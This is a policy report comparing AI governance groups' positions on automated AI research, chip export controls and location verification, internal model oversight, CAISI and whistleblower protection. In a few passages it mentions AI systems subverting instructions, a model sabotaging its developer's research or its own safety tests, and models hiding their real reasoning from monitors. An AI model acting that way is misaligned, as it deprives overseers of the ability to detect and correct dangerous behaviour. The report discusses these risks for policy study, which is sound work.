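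GovAI researchers apply similar reasoning to AI agents, which can make phone calls or buy goods on a user's behalf. A 2025 paper led by Alan Chan proposes shared technical systems that would link each agent to a responsible person, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harm. Existing methods for logging in to websites could provide part of these systems. With them in place, a bank could find out whose agent had made a fraudulent payment, even if the agent's developer had done nothing to prevent it.

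Adaptation suits misuse and accidents better than loss of control, because society can recover from a bad epidemic but may be unable to recover from AI systems that nobody can stop.

### Automated AI research

GovAI's researchers have different timelines for AI, which show mostly in what they choose to study. The economic work planned for 2026 includes finding ways to track AI's effect on jobs and to understand which workers cope best. Such research is most useful if change takes years. Chan, Winter and their co-authors think AI could automate most, and perhaps all, AI research within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. One GovAI researcher, Sam Manning, works on both subjects, so the staff don't split neatly into two groups.

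Some of their evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The more important question is whether automated research would speed itself up, which Chan and Winter's group measures with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement adds to the effective workforce, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress fades if r is below 1, stays steady if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

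Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Training time and computing power might well also be obstacles. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and at the faster pace, three months would bring about two and a half years of progress. Companies might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving the same model, but nobody knows how far that can go. Experiments may also need more computing power as models grow, in which case the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and his co-authors acknowledge both problems and base their case on how much is at stake.

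The paper's recommendations are more urgent than those of 2023. It calls on governments to learn how far companies have automated their research, find ways to slow or steer that automation, and prepare society for the effects. The options include auditors based inside companies, limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, and the power to pause particular research workloads in data centres. The paper warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, and says governments must prepare these measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. GovAI's earlier proposals relied more on institutions learning as they went.

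The demands have not become firmer as the urgency has grown. Alaga and Schuett said the law should eventually require companies to pause after a failed test, whereas most of the 2026 measures are things policymakers "should consider". Broad authorship may explain some of the caution. Only two of the 22 authors list a GovAI affiliation, and the others include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

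The work on measurement leaves a similar gap. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and other colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how much money goes to computing instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that these metrics come with no clear limit beyond which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some similar figures, but neither company has proposed a level at which it would have to slow down. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research work that its AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

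## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on chips, security and government capacity

IAPS shares GovAI's concern about automated AI research, but it writes mainly for officials in Washington and presents most of its advice as national security policy. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes its founding mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying advanced AI. The newer statement in *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* adds a promise to help policymakers and companies "protect innovation". IAPS takes no money from for-profit organizations.

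Much of IAPS's work responds to government requests for advice. It has sent comments to the Commerce Department on what AI developers should report, and to NIST, the federal standards agency, on preventing misuse. In its March 2025 submission to the White House science office, IAPS called on the government to build trust in American AI, prepare to adapt as the technology changes, and deny advantages to adversaries.

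### Keeping advanced chips out of China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. IAPS supports these export controls because it regards computing power as a strategic resource, as oil and steel once were. IAPS wants the government to limit the sales it still permits, stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy, and catch smugglers.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line. Exporters had to keep their sales of a chip model in China below half of its American sales. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) argued that sales within this limit would still dramatically improve China's capabilities. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also concluded that the sales would help Chinese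 companies train frontier models in the short term. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under these licences.

The amount of smuggling is very uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate of 100,000 chips in one year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. It also quotes Erich Grunewald of IAPS, who put smuggled chips at between a tenth and a half of China's capacity to train AI models. If better algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year, they could make up for the loss of those chips in about five weeks at the low end of Grunewald's range and about seven and a half months at the high end, so perfect enforcement might delay Chinese developers by about that long.

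BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) expects that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not be enough. The report therefore recommends checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could start using within about a year. Before a sale, an exporter could search company records for hidden Chinese owners. Afterwards, an auditor could visit the buyer's data centre or direct a video tour, although a dishonest owner could stage the tour or fake it with AI.

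IAPS has written a brief on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected. These whistleblowers could include smugglers' employees and business partners, who may know more about the smuggling than any auditor. The Senate has passed the bill, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### How location verification works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) compares ways to verify a chip's location. In the most promising one, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a request and times its answer, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

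Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. Suppose the server receives the answer 10 milliseconds after sending its request. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer or route it through another computer, but the added delay only makes the chip look farther from Singapore. A direct radio link could carry the signal about 50% faster than fibre, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km, still short of mainland China.

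Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit. An unsigned document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on Brass and Aarne's work and explains how to get a better estimate. The servers first send messages to one another over known distances to measure how delay relates to distance on local networks. Each server then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest delay, because congestion can only slow a message down. The combined results from several servers show the area where the chip must be. In one European test, this kind of method was accurate to within 100 km.

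That is precise enough for Singapore, but not always for Taiwan, which is about 130 km from mainland China at its closest point. The document recommends more servers near such borders, or satellite positioning as a second check. It also recommends flagging a chip only after repeated suspicious readings over hours or days, since a network fault could make an honest owner look guilty.

The system would be cheap compared with the chips it protects. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports IAPS's estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS thought introducing it could take as little as six months.

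### How smugglers could evade it

A smuggler with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. A computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer location checks meant for a chip running in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

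Delay checks also reveal little during shipping and storage, as Avellar points out, because a chip in a box cannot respond. A smuggled chip that never reconnects may look the same as a broken one. A registry would help by recording who should have each chip, provided owners had to report sales and breakdowns. Investigators could then visit an owner whose chips had stopped responding.

A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese company rented it over the internet. IAPS says Chinese developers already rent American computing power on a large scale from data centres outside China. It wants the government to prohibit remote access to controlled chips. Location checks also do nothing about chips that China makes itself.

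### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether advanced chips sold abroad have reached countries such as China. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

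That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's products support Foster's account. The company built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, and around the start of December 2026 it said that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software.

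Eastland reported that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Even then, the Commerce Department might not require delay-based checks. The March version of the bill gave the department a year to impose a requirement and let it choose "periodic on-site audits" instead, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who claims no legal expertise. Audits would need to be unannounced, because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips to replace the missing ones. Some opponents fear government surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund answers that companies would hold the location data and tell officials only if they found credible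 evidence of smuggling or tampering.

### Stolen and unreleased models

Export controls achieve much less if a rival can steal a finished model. The thief needs only the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and enough chips to run it. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judged that AI companies' security was probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers such as foreign governments.

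The subject became more urgent in 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to release publicly. In response, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* asked the government to develop standards for highly secure data centres and run a small trial of advanced protections to learn whether they were feasible and what they would cost. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies detect threats, but companies could decline.

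Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A dangerous model could sabotage its developer's research during such a period, before anyone outside had tested it, and some models may never be released. Rosen and Covino say the government's existing testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies plan to release. They want CAISI to negotiate access to internal models too.

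Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for the reports on internal model use that companies make under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers also report whether people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down. If models stopped showing their real reasoning, supervisors would lose one of their best ways to notice a dangerous plan. Officials would learn more about internal models from these measures but would gain no power to stop a company from using one.

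### Preparing the government

Rosen and Covino want the government to be able to respond quickly to AI incidents. A reserve of AI experts would receive security clearances in advance, and an emergency council would call on them if an incident became serious enough. CAISI would have a permanent legal basis and at least $84 million a year, and it would test models for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research.

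A 2026 executive order adopted part of this agenda by creating a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The process covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), IAPS staff asked the government to also consider biological, chemical and AI research abilities, and to include models that companies keep for internal use.

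IAPS also wants better communication with China. Its *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular talks before a crisis, and a later memo proposes a standard written form for reporting serious incidents. If the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had instead targeted a Chinese company, the Chinese government might have needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate, and such a form would have helped.

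Rosen and Covino would tie warning signs to responses agreed in advance. If intelligence agencies saw AI capabilities approaching a dangerous level, the government might tighten export controls or spend more on automated defences. Neither response would slow an American company, even if its own model triggered the warning.

### What IAPS believes

| Policy | Belief behind it | Does IAPS state it? |
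|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal models | AI may soon automate AI research | Yes |
| Export controls | Competition with China matters for security | Yes |
| Export controls | Computing power will remain a bottleneck | Partly; it calls compute scarce and controllable now |
| No call for a halt | Alignment is tractable, or a halt is unattainable | No |

Rosen and Covino write that fully automated researchers "may exist within several years" and could speed up the development of better AI. They say that model performance doubles every four months and that China is seven to eight months behind. By those figures, American models are about two doublings ahead, although their memo does not define the measure of performance. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* warns of rapid and unpredictable jumps in ability. IAPS therefore takes fast progress seriously, but it has not committed to a takeoff speed.

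The belief about computing power is less secure. Because algorithms keep improving, export controls cannot keep a given ability, even a dangerous one, from China forever. They can still preserve an American lead if developers in both countries learn the new methods at about the same rate.

IAPS's reasons for not calling for a halt to AI are less clear. Another of its papers, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, lists takeover by misaligned AI among three severe risks, so IAPS has not dismissed MIRI's main fear. Joe O'Brien, one of its researchers, says that alignment and control still need fundamental research. IAPS also proposes "differential automation", in which companies direct enough of their AI-assisted research toward safety and security. This makes sense only if AI can do useful safety work before it becomes too dangerous to trust, which MIRI doubts. The proposal suggests some optimism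 about alignment, but IAPS might also think a halt is impossible and support the proposal as the best remaining option. It may also avoid calling for a halt because an administration that opposes binding AI rules is unlikely to listen to a think tank that demands a ban.

### Do export controls make the race worse?

Export controls could increase the danger they are meant to reduce. China may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, which is an easy conclusion to draw from IAPS's aim of preserving the American advantage. It may respond by spending more on its own chips and speeding up its AI projects, and it would then have less reason to trust American proposals for a joint slowdown.

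The main reply is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Selling China more chips would shrink the lead and put more pressure on American companies to hurry. IAPS also says controls on chipmaking machines have significantly delayed China's efforts to make AI chips, which suggests that greater Chinese spending has not cancelled out the effect of the controls. Avellar argues that location checks and inspections developed for export controls could later help countries verify an international AI agreement, though China might distrust tools designed to enforce American sanctions.

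The reply is convincing about the danger of losing the lead, but weaker about how companies would use it. If China is seven to eight months behind, the United States could spend several months on safety without losing its lead. But export controls do nothing about competition between American companies, which may be only weeks apart. Rosen and Covino ask companies only for voluntary commitments to devote some of their computing power to safety, so a company could use the whole lead to build its next model.

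## Americans for Responsible Innovation's agenda for Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* lists 26 requests to the federal government. They include many of the chip controls that IAPS wants, but also cover deepfakes, elections and artists' rights. None of the requests would stop a company from training a more powerful model.

| Group in ARI's list | Requests | Share | Examples |
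|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 6 | 23% | Chatbots must disclose that they aren't human; ban on deceptive AI content in federal elections |
| Emerging risks | 6 | 23% | Required tests for dangerous capabilities; screening of DNA orders; liability for AI agents |
| National security | 5 | 19% | Stronger export controls; identity checks by cloud companies; better security at AI labs |
| Measures that cut across issues | 5 | 19% | A law establishing CAISI; whistleblower protection; computing power for academics |
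| Innovation | 4 | 15% | Faster permits for data centres; money for medical AI |

About 8 of the 26 requests would help with catastrophic risk, more than for any other subject. These include most of the requests on emerging risks, as well as those to strengthen CAISI and protect whistleblowers. Only one request is about jobs, and it is for better data on AI's effect on the labour market. None mentions children. These counts are a rough guide, since a research grant and a national system of export controls each count as one request.

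Several of ARI's requests on catastrophic risk are mild. ARI wants developers to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify what should happen if the tests find them. Reporting to its proposed incident database would be voluntary, whereas California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports. DNA screening could do more against bioterrorism, because a DNA synthesis company that checks its orders can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they used.

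ARI also opposes preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state AI laws, until strong federal rules exist. That leaves room for compromise, but ARI seems to require a lot in return. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed twice-yearly audits of the largest developers and fines of up to $1 million a day, both stricter than anything in the three state laws. Their draft would also have overridden state rules on model development for three years. ArcaMax reported that Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake".

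The request for academic computing power concerns the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers and students access to computers and data. Congress's 2026 spending package included $30 million for it, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). At the 2025 prices in MIRI's draft treaty, $30 million would buy about 960 H100 chips, which would need more than three years to train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Academics could use the chips to study existing models and check companies' claims, but not to build models that rival the largest.

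### Children and workers

Child safety is much more prominent in ARI's campaigns than in its list. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, Carson (2026) supports a "duty of care" that would require technology companies to take reasonable steps against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design, and could make them liable if they didn't.

He also attacked a White House plan to override state AI laws while sparing child-protection laws that apply generally. Under the plan, states could still ban people from sharing child abuse material, but they could not regulate how companies develop AI models before release. The plan would also threaten frontier safety laws such as SB 53, so parents and people who fear extinction from AI both have reason to oppose it.

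In September 2026, ARI announced a new arm for state policy. It will work on frontier risks and threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

### A law for CAISI

Congress has not formally authorized CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. Each administration can therefore change CAISI's purpose fairly easily, as the Trump administration did when it removed "safety" from the name. CAISI writes voluntary standards and tests models that companies choose to share. It can also examine models that are already public, and in November 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models. It cannot demand an unreleased model or delay a release. Its 2026 budget was at most $10 million, less than GovAI spent in 2025.

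Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 to establish the body in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center make agreements with companies to run classified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center's director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal pay rules, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

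The bill denies the centre any regulatory or enforcement power. It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it. If a developer shared results showing that its model can help someone make a virus, California could not use those results to restrict the model, though it could presumably act on evidence from elsewhere. This protection gives companies a reason to cooperate, which matters while testing is voluntary. But the government could learn of a danger and be unable to use its best evidence to respond.

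The new legal basis would expire after five years. If superintelligence arrived in the 2030s, the legal basis would still be in force only if a later Congress had renewed it.

The committee approved the bill unanimously but put off deciding on funding. The bill authorizes $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IAPS wants at least $84 million.

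*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the full House had not voted by mid-September, when Obernolte said a combined package of AI bills might be ready in December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported that ARI has endorsed a Senate bill that would also authorize CAISI. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law.

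The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI a stronger role. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify the independent auditors of large developers. CAISI could then have influenced how carefully auditors examined companies, without power over the companies themselves.

### Protection for people who report dangers

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn", a phrase ARI uses in its list.

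According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the letter's signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were still legal. For example, an engineer might know that a company is about to release a model that can help make a pathogen. If no law forbids the release, these laws wouldn't protect the engineer, who could lose both job and equity for speaking up.

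Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would narrow this gap. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific public danger. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Workers would have six years to file a claim. They would not receive a reward, unlike people who report chip smuggling under the bill in the previous section.

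The word "specific" may limit how much the law helps with loss of control. An employee who finds that a model sabotaged its own safety tests could point to a specific danger, but one who believes nobody knows how to align the next model might not be able to. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections.

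ARI organized a letter supporting the AI whistleblower bill, and consumer and civil liberties groups were among those who signed it. In ARI's *Tech Policy Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill*, Carson compared whistleblowers to an early warning alarm. ARI's list doesn't include a power to halt dangerous work, so a whistleblower's warning would face the same limit as a report under the state laws.

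In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

### What ARI and Carson expect

ARI warns in its list that "misuse and misalignment" of powerful AI could become dangerous as the technology improves "over the coming years". The list gives no date for human-level AI or superintelligence, and no view on takeoff speed or how hard alignment will be. The range of requests suggests that ARI doesn't consider any one scenario likely enough to outweigh the rest. Some requests also depend on having enough time to work. Recruiting experts into government and collecting data for future models would do little good if a takeoff began next year.

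Speaking more freely for himself, Carson predicted in Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) that machines would soon displace the work people do. He thought most people would then spend the next 20 to 50 years asking what makes a good life. His forecast is about work rather than superintelligence, and he seems to assume that people will still be in charge of their lives.

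He also fears misaligned AI and loss of control, and argues that today's harms make both harder to handle, because institutions will be weaker if AI has weakened democracy and people's ability to think clearly. The argument applies well to deceptive election videos, but it does much less to explain why artists should be able to keep their work out of training data, which ARI also wants.

There is also a political reason for a broad agenda. Carson told Roll Call that voters' worries, especially about jobs and children's safety, would eventually push Congress to regulate AI. Polls give him some support. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But voters who want protection for their children may not care much about testing frontier models,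 so ARI still has to persuade legislators to do both.

Public opinion also conflicts with ARI's goal of faster permits for data centres. Voters in dozens of places chose to restrict data centres in November 2026.

### Public First and the midterms

In 2025, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First, a group separate from ARI, to elect candidates who favour AI regulation. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors. Its two super PACs, one for each party, can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates' campaigns.

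Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action in February 2026. Anthropic eventually gave $40 million, half of the $80 million that the group raised according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, over six times CAISI's annual budget, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, is backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. It spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, although NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that many of its candidates had safe seats and two of the races had not yet been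 called.

It is hard to tell from these totals what the money achieved. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election, and that a national swing toward Democrats decided many contests. The networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. He lost a June primary in which Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

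Public First's spending of more than $1.6 million helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly win her North Carolina primary in March, and in June she cosponsored Obernolte's CAISI bill. She already led a Democratic commission on AI, so her cosponsorship doesn't show that the money changed her position, but the race shows how Public First can help ARI's agenda by keeping a sympathetic legislator in office.

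Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill they all support may therefore still need up to four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required. Public First supported Republicans partly for this reason, but several of those candidates lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

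### Anthropic's influence

Some critics think AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from competition. Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, says Anthropic and OpenAI favour rules that small companies cannot afford to follow, which would leave the two with a "duopoly". Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), an opinion column, repeats his argument.

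Anthropic replies that opponents of regulation already had far more money and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made important decisions. Carson says that Public First defends the public interest and that polls show strong support for safeguards.

The charge of protectionism doesn't fit ARI's platform well. ARI wants reporting rules for the largest models, which most small companies don't build. It also wants liability for AI agents and limits on training data, which would cost Anthropic money too. ARI reports funding from philanthropies connected to the founders of eBay and Facebook, and Anthropic's known donations went to Public First Action rather than ARI.

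Still, Carson leads ARI and helped found a group that depends on Anthropic for half its money, so he has a reason to avoid demands that Anthropic would strongly oppose. But ARI's caution, such as not asking for a power to halt training, probably has more to do with what it thinks Congress will pass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower progress in AI capabilities, which goes further than anything on ARI's list.

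The connection could hurt Carson politically even if it has no effect on ARI's policies. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that he is likely to run in 2028 but has not made a final decision. Some people urging him to run fear that AI could kill or enslave humanity before the election, a view neither he nor ARI has endorsed. Politico polling suggests that Americans barely distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, so many voters may see its donations as ordinary industry money.

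## Measures backed by groups that expect different futures

Several of the eight groups call for some of the same measures, such as tracking advanced chips and protecting whistleblowers. This is weak evidence that they share an outlook, since people can want the same law for different reasons. Five public episodes in 2025 and 2026 reveal more about the groups' outlooks, because in each one all the groups faced the same question at about the same time.

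### Federal preemption of state AI laws

In mid-2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how it failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn had accepted a compromise text, but the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the text might not do what she wanted. Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She then joined an effort to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because the moratorium's champion, Ted Cruz, had already given up and backed its removal. Transformer gives Encode and ARI much of the credit for building the coalition against the moratorium.

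Encode argued mainly from present harms. Its vice president for public policy, Adam Billen, warned that eliminating state laws would expose people to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud, according to Encode. Yet Encode's *Our values and priorities* also warns of catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. No state had a frontier safety law at the time, so anyone worried mainly about catastrophe was defending laws that did not exist yet. Billen's examples gave many more people a reason to object.

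President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same aims through a December 2025 executive order, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, particularly those that compel disclosures, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. California's SB 53 fits that description well.

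The order has had less effect than its wording suggests. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress. Jung notes that the Commerce Department had not published its list by June 2026, and that this delay held up a planned federal disclosure standard and the threat to withhold broadband money from states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law seven months later. The administration has also put political pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

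Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about cost. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks for a limited period of preemption, so that companies face one predictable standard while Congress writes a lasting one. On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), labor unions and other groups warned in a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute that a weak and rigid federal framework would quickly leave people without protection as AI changed. In June 2026, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI organized a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers opposed the preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, according to ARI's *In the News*.

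The state laws are the policy Encode wants. Someone who wants a worldwide halt would find them inadequate, since no state can negotiate a treaty and none of the three laws lets an official stop a training run. But that person could still oppose federal preemption, because it would block any much stronger law a state might pass after a disaster.

These two opponents of preemption could split over a compromise. ARI objects to preemption only until strong federal rules exist. The June draft offered tougher audits and fines in exchange for a three-year override of state rules on model development. If the most dangerous period falls within those three years, new state laws might come too late, and stronger federal rules now would be worth more. If AI progress is slow, the states would lose several rounds of legislation but could start again afterwards. Short timelines can therefore favor a deal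 that ARI's president called a "generational mistake", but only if the federal rules address the danger, which audits and fines might not do if alignment is hard.

Congress had not passed a general override by autumn 2026. A trade remains possible, since the June draft came from both a Republican and a Democrat.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It specifies no date, compute threshold or enforcement method.

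People with very different expectations could sign a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree on a safe method. Some might sign because they think alignment is fairly easy and the prohibition will be short, others because they think alignment will take generations and the prohibition will last that long. A signer who expects superintelligence around 2050 gives up little, while one who expects it in 2028 is asking governments to act immediately.

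The scientific condition could be hard to meet. In the 2023 survey cited earlier, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. If consensus meant that nine in ten experts put the risk below 10%, that share would have to fall from 38% to 10%. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when consensus has been reached.

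A person's signature on an open letter doesn't commit an employer, so the groups' own platforms are a better guide to where agreement ends:

| Organization | Prohibition in its platform? | Closest published position |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | A treaty with no end date |
| ControlAI | Yes | At least twenty years without superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Yes, and it covers much weaker systems | A pause until AI is safe and under democratic control |
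| Center for AI Safety | No | Deterrence while governments develop verification |
| Encode | No | Disclosure and outside audits |
| GovAI | No | Its researchers propose pauses after failed safety tests |
| IAPS | No | Chip controls and oversight of internal models |
| ARI | No | Required tests, with no set consequence for failing them |

The three supporters would lift a prohibition under different conditions. MIRI presents its draft treaty as one answer to widespread calls for a ban, but its conditions for lifting the ban are mostly technical. PauseAI comes closest to the statement's second condition because it wants people outside the AI companies to have a say even after researchers solve alignment. ControlAI would keep the ban for at least twenty years, even if scientists reached agreement in ten.

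The other five may share most of MIRI's fears about superintelligence, but any of several concerns could keep them from endorsing a prohibition. Hendrycks expects a full-speed race to superintelligence to end in a loss of control, but he rejects a voluntary moratorium because he thinks countries would cheat. IAPS advises an administration that opposes binding rules, and Encode needs allies who have never thought about superintelligence. Encode also lists extreme concentration of power among the dangers it wants to prevent, and a ban strict enough to work would give governments a great deal of power.

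### Preparing to slow down

A milder request attracted wider support. A total of 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

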